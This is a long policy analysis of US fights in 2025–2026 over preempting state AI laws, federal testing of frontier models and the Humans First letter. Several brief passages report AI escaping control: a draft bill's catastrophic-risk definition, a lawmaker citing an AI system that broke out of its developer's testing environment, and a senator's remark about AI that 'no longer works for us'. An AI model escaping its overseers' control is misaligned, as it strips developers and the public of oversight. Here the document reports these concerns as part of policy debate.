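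Josh Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene and two Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Ron DeSantis, again objected in public. On 26 November, members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties to declare their "strong opposition" to a new moratorium in the defence bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation later credited parents, faith leaders, unions and state legislators, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

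In early December Republican leaders left the provision out of the bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had called it "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", as quoted in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. The states' rights argument had evidently reached the party's leadership. In one respect this was a more impressive result for the populists than the July vote, because Trump had stayed silent then but had explicitly asked for the provision this time. However, the populists were not solely responsible, since Democrats could have blocked the bill by themselves. Because there was no vote, it is unknown how many Republicans would have joined them.

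### An order that needed no votes

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also declared states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the BEAD broadband fund left over after they had paid for their networks. The leftover money was about $21 billion nationally, roughly half the fund. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make AI systems alter truthful answers. Finally, he asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

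The exemptions in the order applied only to the draft law that Trump's advisers would propose to Congress. Trump said that law should leave states free to protect children, decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. The exemptions didn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

The order could succeed where the moratorium had failed because its opponents, rather than its supporters, had to find the votes. Supporters need a majority of the House and, outside budget reconciliation, 60 senators to override state laws by statute. Opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators to cancel an order that the president wants to keep, because they have to override his veto. About 53 senators had probably opposed the moratorium before Cruz gave up, which was enough to defeat a bill but 14 too few to override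 a veto.

But the order was legally much weaker than the moratorium. The Constitution puts federal laws above state laws, and a president's instructions to his own staff are not federal laws. Every state AI law remained in force the day after Trump signed the order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Bannon, who rarely agrees with civil liberties groups, mocked the order as unenforceable. Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, signed the RAISE Act later that month.

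To get a state law struck down, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. A conflict with federal statute is difficult to show because Congress has passed so little about AI. The task force could also argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork that fell almost entirely on farmers in other states. A free speech challenge has a better chance, at least against a law that requires companies' models to produce particular content.

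The funding threat has a similar weakness. Congress did not make a state's BEAD money depend on its AI laws, and a president usually can't add a condition that Congress left out. A state that lost money could sue and might well win, but its legislators would have to decide whether to pass an AI bill long before a court ruled.

The FTC acted on its part of the order on 1 July 2026, when its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so it doesn't bind judges.

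The statement turns the complaint about censorship into a legal argument. If Colorado makes a company change a truthful answer to avoid a discriminatory result, the company is supposedly deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. Cruz had made the same complaint about "DEI speech police". The argument is weak against frontier-safety laws, because publishing a plan to prevent bioweapons doesn't change a chatbot's answers. Keeping speech out of the text of a catastrophic-risk law therefore gives it some legal protection. That protection is incomplete, because Trump's order also targeted laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and frontier-safety laws consist largely of disclosure requirements.

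Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on it. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast reported EPIC's complaint that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, since Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once. Still, the administration got much of what it wanted without having to defend its legal theory, and at the end of November 2026 the task force was still waiting for a first ruling.

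### The March framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the recommendations that Trump had ordered. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI.

The framework was partly an attempt to win over, with concessions, the coalition that had defeated the moratorium in July 2025. It offered something to parents, artists and towns worried about data centres, and it asked Congress to forbid officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons. These provisions were close to Blackburn's "4 Cs". The framework did little about catastrophic risk. The White House wanted national-security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models, but it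 proposed no duties for the companies that build them and opposed creating a new federal regulator. EPIC called the result "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The approach had some success with Blackburn, who was already writing her own preemption bill. She had recast her children's legislation to suit the administration's policy on state laws, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The coalition had therefore lost the senator whose vote had been decisive against the moratorium in 2025. It had also lost Greene, who left Congress in January.

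Even so, no law resulted. Cruz reportedly planned to take a package of AI bills through the Commerce Committee on 29 July, but he wanted the administration's approval first. He cancelled the session, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

### A trade with a Democrat

To get the votes, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had helped lead the House's AI task force, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had led her to support the bill. Neither party could have passed its part of the bill alone. Republicans would get a pause in state regulation, and Democrats would get the first federal duties on frontier developers.

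The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft published on 4 June 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must cause the harm by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon using knowledge that isn't public, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition is much narrower than the one in Hawley's testing bill, which could cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

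Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing these risks and admit outside auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years.

Reports disagreed about which state laws the clause would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) included a California law on training data but predicted that Illinois's new frontier-safety bill would survive. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the clause could override all three state frontier laws. DLA Piper was probably right, because requiring a safety plan for a frontier model plainly regulates model development, and the sponsors later named those same laws as their target.

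Much of the July coalition rejected the trade. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican on the party's right wing, called preemption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 98 of them were Republicans. Fewer legislators signed than in June 2025, but the parties were still almost evenly balanced. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and the head of a flight attendants' union also gave a "hard no".

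Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had a harder choice, since he worried about catastrophic risk and agreed with most of the draft. He defended the outside audits, saying that not relying on them was riskier than relying on them, but he opposed the preemption because "the states should continue to lead". NetChoice, a technology trade group, was also unhappy and warned that the audits could expose trade secrets. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Jung (2026) argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan deal however hard the White House pushed. The reaction to the draft suggests that such a deal would be difficult, because each concession to one side reduced support on the other.

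### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill on 23 July under a new name, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the June draft with the version described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models, schools, jobs, cybersecurity and research | Frontier models only |
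| State rules it overrides | Regulation of AI model development, for three years | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk; no end date in the summary |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million in yearly revenue | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of AI spending |
| Outside checks | Audits twice a year, ending after three years unless Congress renews them | Yearly audits for large developers, continuous assessment for the very largest |
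| Urgent danger | Prosecutors may seek an injunction | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation | Nothing |
| Speech | A section headed "Preventing censorship and protecting free speech" | Nothing |

Without the speech section, the bill was close to a pure catastrophic-risk law, with nothing about bias, misinformation or lawful opinion. The loss of the whistleblower section is harder to defend. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that an employee could still report a danger through the bill's channel but would have no protection against being fired for it.

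The change to preemption mattered most for the coalition. The moratorium would have affected state laws on children, artists, rents and hiring, and frontier safety was only a minor part of the argument over it. The FRONTIER Act spares general laws, laws that protect minors, and rules for businesses that merely use AI. According to the summary, its preemption clause is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes", such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Parents and singers in Tennessee would lose no protections. The people with the most reason to object are those who want states to address catastrophic risk, and they had barely featured in the 2025 campaign.

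Supporters can answer that a federal duty would replace what the states lose, and would cover every state. That is a fair trade if the federal rules are at least as strong and officials enforce them. If a future commerce secretary let the audits become a formality, New York could not require its own. The clause is also ambiguous, because it forbids "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that a law already in force isn't new, although the sponsors' list of targets shows that they meant the clause to cover existing laws too.

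The Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act didn't sound like populists, and none of the three mentioned censorship. Scott Franklin of Florida liked that the bill left small companies alone. Erin Houchin of Indiana came closer to Hawley's reasoning. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), she cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

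The House sent the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no later action.

### Utah

Early in 2026, Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had called ten years "a lifetime in technology", directly tested states' right to regulate AI by introducing HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in the Utah House of Representatives. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow one plan for preventing catastrophic harm and another for protecting children. It would also have required them to report serious safety incidents and barred them from punishing employees who raised concerns.

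The Utah bill therefore covered catastrophic risk and children but not political speech. It would not have dictated which opinions a chatbot could express or the details of a company's safety plan, so conservatives who feared another misinformation office had little to object to. Utah also had a record of regulating AI without much controversy, and in 2025 it had passed a law on chatbots that offer mental-health support. Its Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had publicly defended the states' power to make such rules.

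In February the White House told Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, in a short memo that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". It objected that the bill went against the administration's AI agenda, and nobody accused the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, of censorship. The bill died when the session ended in early March.

The memo probably wasn't the only cause. Companies had their own reasons to resist the bill, and Utah's legislature sits for just 45 days, so any delay can stop a bill from passing. But the White House had a much easier task in Utah than in the US Senate. With three weeks left, it only had to make a few Republican leaders unwilling to give floor time to a bill the president disliked, rather than win a vote or a lawsuit. In 2025, Republican senators could point to their governors and attorneys general as a reason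 to defy the White House. Utah's legislators could have pointed to Cox in the same way, but defiance might have put the state's broadband money at risk.

This pressure works mainly on Republicans. A Democratic governor loses little by annoying Trump, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of his order. A Republican legislator may face a primary challenger endorsed by Trump. The order has therefore had the least effect in the Democratic states whose laws its supporters complained about most, apart from Colorado. It has been most effective in states where conservatives might have written their own frontier AI law.

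Celeste Maloy, a Republican from the same state, later took up a similar cause in Congress. In November 2026, she and two Democrats published the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a frontier-safety bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy said that companies building the most powerful systems should "show they've done their homework" first, and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

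### Florida

Ron DeSantis was a more powerful opponent of preemption than Fiefia, and he objected on different grounds. When the defence-bill plan became public in November 2025, he called it a subsidy to Big Tech and said it would stop states from protecting people against the censorship of political speech and against apps that prey on children. He saw state law as a remedy for censorship by the companies, and in 2021 he had signed a law that tried to stop social media platforms from banning political candidates. After Trump announced his executive order, DeSantis replied that such an order can't override state legislation, though Congress could.

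In December 2025 DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights", which became SB 482. The bill would have required a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, and made companies tell users when they were talking to a machine. It would also have protected people's names and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies, and barred state agencies from buying AI from companies tied to China and other hostile countries. It placed no duty on frontier developers to prevent mass death or loss of control.

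The Florida Senate passed the bill by a wide margin, but the House never brought it to a vote in the regular session, which ended in March 2026. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker, preferred to leave AI to the federal government, as Trump wanted. He had also been feuding with DeSantis for more than a year over immigration, spending and a charity linked to the governor's wife, so Trump's policy may have given him a respectable reason to deny DeSantis a victory. Both chambers did pass a separate bill on data centres, which Trump had said Congress should leave to the states.

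Child safety wasn't enough to save Florida's bill, even though it was supposed to be the most popular cause on the right and Trump's advisers had promised to leave it alone. Utah's bill also failed, but only Utah's included rules on catastrophic risk, so those rules alone can't explain both failures. In both states, a Republican leader in the legislature could let the bill die without a vote, and Trump gave him a reason to do so.

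### The end of 2026

Cruz made another attempt in the Senate in September 2026, when he was negotiating with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would make the leading AI companies design their products to prevent catastrophes. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz said he was concerned with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". In 2025 he had offered no federal safety rules in return for the moratorium.

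His change of position may not reflect a change of heart, since outside reconciliation he needed Democratic support, and Democrats wanted safety rules in return. The populist right had helped block the easier ways to pass preemption, so it was partly responsible for bringing catastrophic risk into the negotiations, even though few populists had asked for that. Semafor described the Senate bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and reported that the senators might introduce it within a week. They had not published any text when that report appeared, and no preemption bill had become law by the end of November.

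Democrats won the House in the midterms and will take over in January 2027, so they have little reason to accept limits on state laws before then. On 19 November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act's most disputed clause as "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Maloy and her Democratic partners published their outline the same day, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling".

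A federal floor would satisfy most of the objections that Republican governors and legislators have raised since 2025, but it would give the companies almost nothing, since states such as New York could still demand more than federal law does. Trump could veto it. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stronger, a question Broadband Breakfast raised before a conference on the subject in December. For example, federal law might require a yearly audit, while a state requires no audit but makes companies report every dangerous incident within a day. The audit would give more warning before an accident and the incident reports would give more after it, so a company that disliked the state law could ask a judge to rule that it was the weaker one.

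## The 2026 dispute over government approval of new AI models

On 15 May 2026 more than 60 allies of Donald Trump asked him to stop companies from releasing their most powerful AI models until the government had tested and approved them. Populists had opposed the moratorium on behalf of states, children and artists, and had hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. This time they put attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons near the top of their list of concerns. Their request also went further than Josh Hawley's testing bill, which would let a company release a model whatever the testers found. Six days later Trump called off signing an order that would only have invited companies to submit their models for tests.

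### The Humans First letter

Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. Its chairwoman, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Steve Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also signed, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. About three dozen signers were church leaders (WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*), more than half of the total. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Geoffrey Miller, who had all campaigned on AI before. None of these reports names a member of Congress among the signers.

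The signers warned of risks to "cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity" and national defence, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. They wrote that the most powerful systems could now or soon help someone design a bioweapon or break into infrastructure. They also complained that some companies had talked openly of selling their best systems to countries with different values.

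All of these dangers come from people who misuse AI or sell it carelessly. Loss of human control, which Miller had put first in his 2025 talk to the national conservatives, doesn't appear in any of the published extracts. Omitting it was probably good tactics, because a pastor can worry about a terrorist using a chatbot without believing that a machine might develop its own aims.

The signers asked for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. They compared this to the controls on nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft. "This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios. But a president can't license a private product by executive order unless a statute gives him that power, and Congress had passed none for AI. The closest existing authority was export-control law.

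The letter touches on speech policy only twice, when the signers list "election integrity" among the things at risk and when they say that people are already using AI for targeted disinformation. Conservatives had attacked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, for policing those subjects. The signers may have been thinking of foreign deepfakes, but an office told to protect elections could delay a model because of its answers about voting machines. A sentence barring officials from judging lawful opinions would have dealt with this, but none of the reports mentions one.

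Kremer had openly raised the grievance about speech a month earlier, when she took over the group. She said "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and silenced doubters about COVID now wanted to develop dangerous AI without restrictions. The quotation comes from the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), an account of how Humans First became a conservative group.

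The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, started the project that later became Humans First. In March 2026 the group drew about 75 people to a church hall in Manhattan. The organisers included a former campaigner from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, one organiser told reporters that the group had received a start-up loan, which it would repay once it had raised donations. Within a month the group had dropped its left wing. Kremer said that the left and the right had turned out to work in "completely different" ways.

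During the March meeting David Sacks, then still Trump's AI adviser, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play". According to X's counter, more than 21 million people saw the post. Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built the group to sell regulation to conservatives, and wrote in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that the founders now "operate in the shadows". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence, and some of its richest donors have funded work on AI risk. The Daily Wire later criticised the group too, and Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused it of using a leftist network to organise protests against data centres.

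Sacks had made a broader version of this charge the previous November, when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of pro-regulation groups to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The facts about the group's origin are largely right. Moskovitz's foundation had funded the Center for AI Safety early on. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from him, that he had not given to the center for several years, and that the group had become independent before she joined. The conservatives involved were not dupes, whatever the group's origin. Joe Allen of *War Room* had been attacking transhumanism for years, and told NBC, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." Bannon had not needed recruiting either. It is fair to say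 that a safety non-profit started the group and that people who already disliked the AI industry joined it. A better test of its grassroots support is whether it can raise money from ordinary conservatives, which Kremer was still trying to do in May.

### The order Trump didn't sign

Trump's advisers were already arguing about testing AI models when the letter arrived. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the administration as having spent a year "systematically dismantling" its predecessor's safety work. The administration now began negotiating with AI laboratories about early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to let the government see their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington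 Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went further in mid-May and suggested licensing AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a fight among the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies over who would do the testing.

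PPC Land (2026) summarised the resulting seven-page draft after Politico published it. The draft would have given the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would then have decided which models hacked well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could have asked whether its model qualified, and could have given the government access to it for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government would have chosen those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and utilities could fix their defences before criminals got similar tools. The drafters added that none of this authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

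Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning he spoke with Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his government post in March, but he had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. One official complained to Lawfare that Sacks then phoned the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on their way to Washington.

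Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review would become a licence that companies needed in practice, that it would slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He also praised the jobs AI was creating and said the order "could have been a blocker" (The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). An anonymous source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Nobody in these accounts objected that the tests would lead to censorship.

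The populists had benefited from this sort of access during the moratorium fight, if Mike Davis's account of his texts to Trump is right. In May 2026 the last people to reach Trump were their opponents. Three phone calls, two of them from men who ran companies that the order would have covered, influenced him more than the sixty signatures did.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The table sets it beside the draft and the letter.

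| | Humans First letter | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if a model is potentially dangerous | No | No |
| Government access | Until officials approve the model | Up to 90 days before other trusted partners get it | Up to 30 days before wider release |
| May officials refuse a release? | Yes | No | No |
| Main dangers to test for | Bioweapons, infrastructure, markets and others | Hacking | Hacking |

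*Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports the 30-day limit, which was the obvious concession to the critics. Sacks now praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The White House posted that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight government overreach (Fortune, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, commended the president for letting national-security agencies test the most powerful models in a "voluntary and timely manner" (AFPI). Many people on the right therefore accepted federal testing, as long as the government had no power to enforce it.

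Humans First deserves little credit for the order. Mythos had put testing on the agenda weeks before the letter, and Trump's advisers never offered what the letter asked for.

### Restrictions without rules

In practice, the ban on licensing did not last the summer. Before the order, officials had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. After it, Anthropic suspended two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Once officials had judged the abilities of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) described two months of restricting and selectively releasing models "with few rules or transparency".

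The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the combination a de facto licensing regime. Sacks had predicted in May that a future administration would turn voluntary review into a permit requirement, but the Trump administration itself did something close to that within weeks. The order's promise did little to prevent this because it covered only "this section" of the order and left the government's other powers unchanged.

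New models now face three kinds of scrutiny. First, companies submit models under voluntary agreements to the Commerce Department's testing centre, Howard Lutnick's former CAISI. Kahn notes that the centre's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information. Second, the June order added the NSA's classified hacking tests and the 30-day window. Third, officials can pressure a company or use export law when a model alarms them, and only this third kind has kept a model off the market.

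Outsiders can't easily judge any of it. Agencies were supposed to design the voluntary framework by 1 August, according to a note by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) to their law firm's clients. In early September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right were still asking the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*).

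This is uncomfortable for both sides on the right. Opponents of approval now have the discretionary control by officials that they said they feared. The populists asked for approval by executive order, but an approval office created that way would answer to a president who, by September, was calling the danger imaginary.

### "A HOAX"

Staff at the AI companies did the most to bring catastrophic risk back to Congress's attention. In July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere signed an open letter asking the United States for a way to slow AI development if necessary (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risk. Some put the odds at about 10%, the figure Hawley quoted in his letter to OpenAI.

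Trump responded on 14 September. In a post reproduced by Solender, he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly applied. In another post that day he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The events of the summer broadly support his claim about government power. But that claim is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, since a government has no reason to hold back a model over an invented danger.

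House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president was only denying that everyone would be dead in 10 years. He noted that the scare had come 49 days before an election, and he thought companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to. Roll Call reported that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, but the House recessed until after the midterms without acting on the warnings.

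More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Ralph Norman of South Carolina, usually a reliable Trump ally, didn't think the risk was a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned colleagues against being "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like "an independent species" and "no longer work for us".

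Kennedy's remark is notable because it is only about loss of control. Still, a dozen or so lawmakers are only about one in twenty congressional Republicans, though MS NOW judged that most of the party didn't want to adopt Trump's position.

Republicans who disagreed with Trump about the danger of AI had trouble agreeing on what to do about it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, said of the danger, "It's not a hoax." He wanted the industry to start by regulating itself, with Congress perhaps writing some of the results into law. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York thought Congress had a proper role. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Officials would use that power after something had gone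 wrong, whereas Humans First wanted a decision before a model was released. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch the day after Trump's posts.

Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described other Republican lawmakers who dismissed the warnings as a "blatant money grab" and trusted the technology much more than they trusted the largest companies making it.

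### Who gains from approval?

One form of the suspicion about money is what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator meant to control an industry ends up serving its biggest firms, often because those firms helped to write the rules. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He wrote on X that the company was deliberately stirring up fear to get regulation that favoured it, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

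Approval could favour large firms because the cost of review is fixed. If getting a model through review costs $20 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Large firms could also influence the tests. Few people outside the leading laboratories know how to examine a frontier model, so an agency would probably borrow the laboratories' methods and hire their staff. Even the voluntary scheme in the May draft would have let a developer help choose which "trusted partners" got powerful hacking tools early, and a bank left off that list might reasonably complain.

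OpenAI and Anthropic also gave critics arguments in June 2026, when they published proposals eight days apart for regulating themselves and their rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the tests and thresholds its system would depend on. Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Bannon's co-signers had compared AI to aviation a month earlier, so the populists who denounce such companies as "unelected elites" were asking for something close to what Anthropic wanted.

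Defenders of regulation usually answer that small firms can be exempt. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal applied only to developers above certain limits, such as $100 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with $5 billion. Exemptions work for those plans but don't help Humans First much, because its signers want approval for any potentially dangerous model, and a small company can build one, especially by modifying somebody else's. The letter's supporters would have to choose between exempting small companies to protect competition and including them to keep the safety rule complete, or have taxpayers pay for small developers' tests.

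Events since October 2025 are also hard to reconcile with a clever plot by Anthropic. In February 2026, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The company then lost several weeks of sales of its two best models because of export controls. Anthropic may have had a strategy and misjudged who would be regulating it, but it kept asking for government testing after it had learned what hostile officials could do to it.

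The industry was also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the May draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies developing advanced models, lobbied against it. Any suspicion of motives should apply to them as well. The safety groups and the companies aren't one bloc either. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, published in autumn 2025, reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and to other non-profits because it suspected that somebody was coordinating its critics.

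Trump's version of the argument contradicts Sacks's. If strong rules would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", those companies can't be asking for them in order to get rich. The two arguments are compatible only if the companies want weak rules and expect to get them. That is plausible, and it is a reason to write strong rules.

Distrust of the companies is a weaker argument against government approval than its opponents think. If Anthropic exaggerates what its models can do because fear sells, an independent government test would reveal it, and nobody else is in a position to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute has run similar tests for hacking. Its tests and OpenAI's own found that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, so people no longer have to take Anthropic's word for that danger. Tests of this kind neither support nor refute the estimate of a 10% chance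 of extinction, which remains a judgement. The Humans First signers drew the populist conclusion: "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves."

In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a broader group asked the Senate for measures against regulatory capture. They called for standards set by the government, "not AI companies", along with compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI and Toscano's institute signed alongside Common Cause and Public Citizen. The signers wrote of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and wanted more examination of models before deployment, but did not ask for government approval. They did not mention misinformation or political bias.

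### China and the next president

A week after Trump signed the June order, Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that an "FDA for AI" could cause the US to lose the race because "We're only six to nine months ahead of China." By that estimate, a 90-day review would use up between a third and a half of the lead, and a 30-day review between a ninth and a sixth. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, which is longer than the whole lead, and certifying a new airliner takes years. Anyone who cites aviation as a model for AI therefore has to explain how the review would be faster.

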